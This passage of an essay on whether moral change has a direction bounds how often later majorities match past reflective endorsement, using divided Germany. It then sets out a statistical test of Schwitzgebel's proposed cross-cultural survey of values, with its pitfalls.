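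Divided countries offer a different kind of test. Germans on both sides of the postwar border had much the same history until 1945, but by reunification East Germans were considerably more accepting of mothers in paid work. What the Germans of 1945 would have endorsed on reflection can't have been both yes and no. On any yes-or-no issue where the two later majorities disagreed, at most one of them matched it. If the two sides disagreed on a share d of issues, the average q for the two can't be higher than

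1 − d ÷ 2.

If East and West Germans disagreed on 20% of issues, the ceiling would be 0.9. The true figure could be lower, because both sides could have drifted away from endorsement together. The two populations also differed somewhat from the start, because millions of people moved west before the Berlin Wall went up.

### Measuring the direction of moral change

Schwitzgebel's proposed survey of values across cultures and centuries would address the broader question of whether moral change has any consistent direction. He imagines that each culture has 26 values, each a number from −1 to +1. One society might put racial equality at +0.8 and another at −0.3. If values follow a random walk, no position should be hard to leave, and any trend should be temporary and equally likely to go in either direction. If history tends towards the moral truth, cultures near certain positions should stay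 there or soon return, and cultures far away should gradually approach them.

A tester could look for a magnetic value, m, by fitting

change per century = k × (m − current value) + noise.

A random walk has a k of zero. If m is 0.8 and k is 0.1, a culture at −0.6 should rise by about 0.14 in a century, while one at 0.9 should fall by 0.01. But the calculation can find magnets that don't exist. A culture near the end of the scale can only move towards the middle, and a culture that historians have rated too low will seem to rise when they next rate it correctly. The tester should therefore run the same calculation on simulated random walks with the same limits and measurement error.

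A reader of Schwitzgebel's post raised the harder problem that a random walk with momentum can look like a steady trend. Comparing cultures helps tell the two apart only if the cultures developed separately, and few did once empires and trade connected most of the world.

If values wander at random, q is about 0.5 on issues where the majority changed sides, so a good forecasting record on those issues is no evidence of skill at predicting endorsement. A clear common direction would remove that objection, but it wouldn't show that q is high. Schwitzgebel acknowledges, crediting the philosopher François Kammerer, that history might have a direction for reasons other than moral progress, for instance because capitalist societies tend to dominate the rest.
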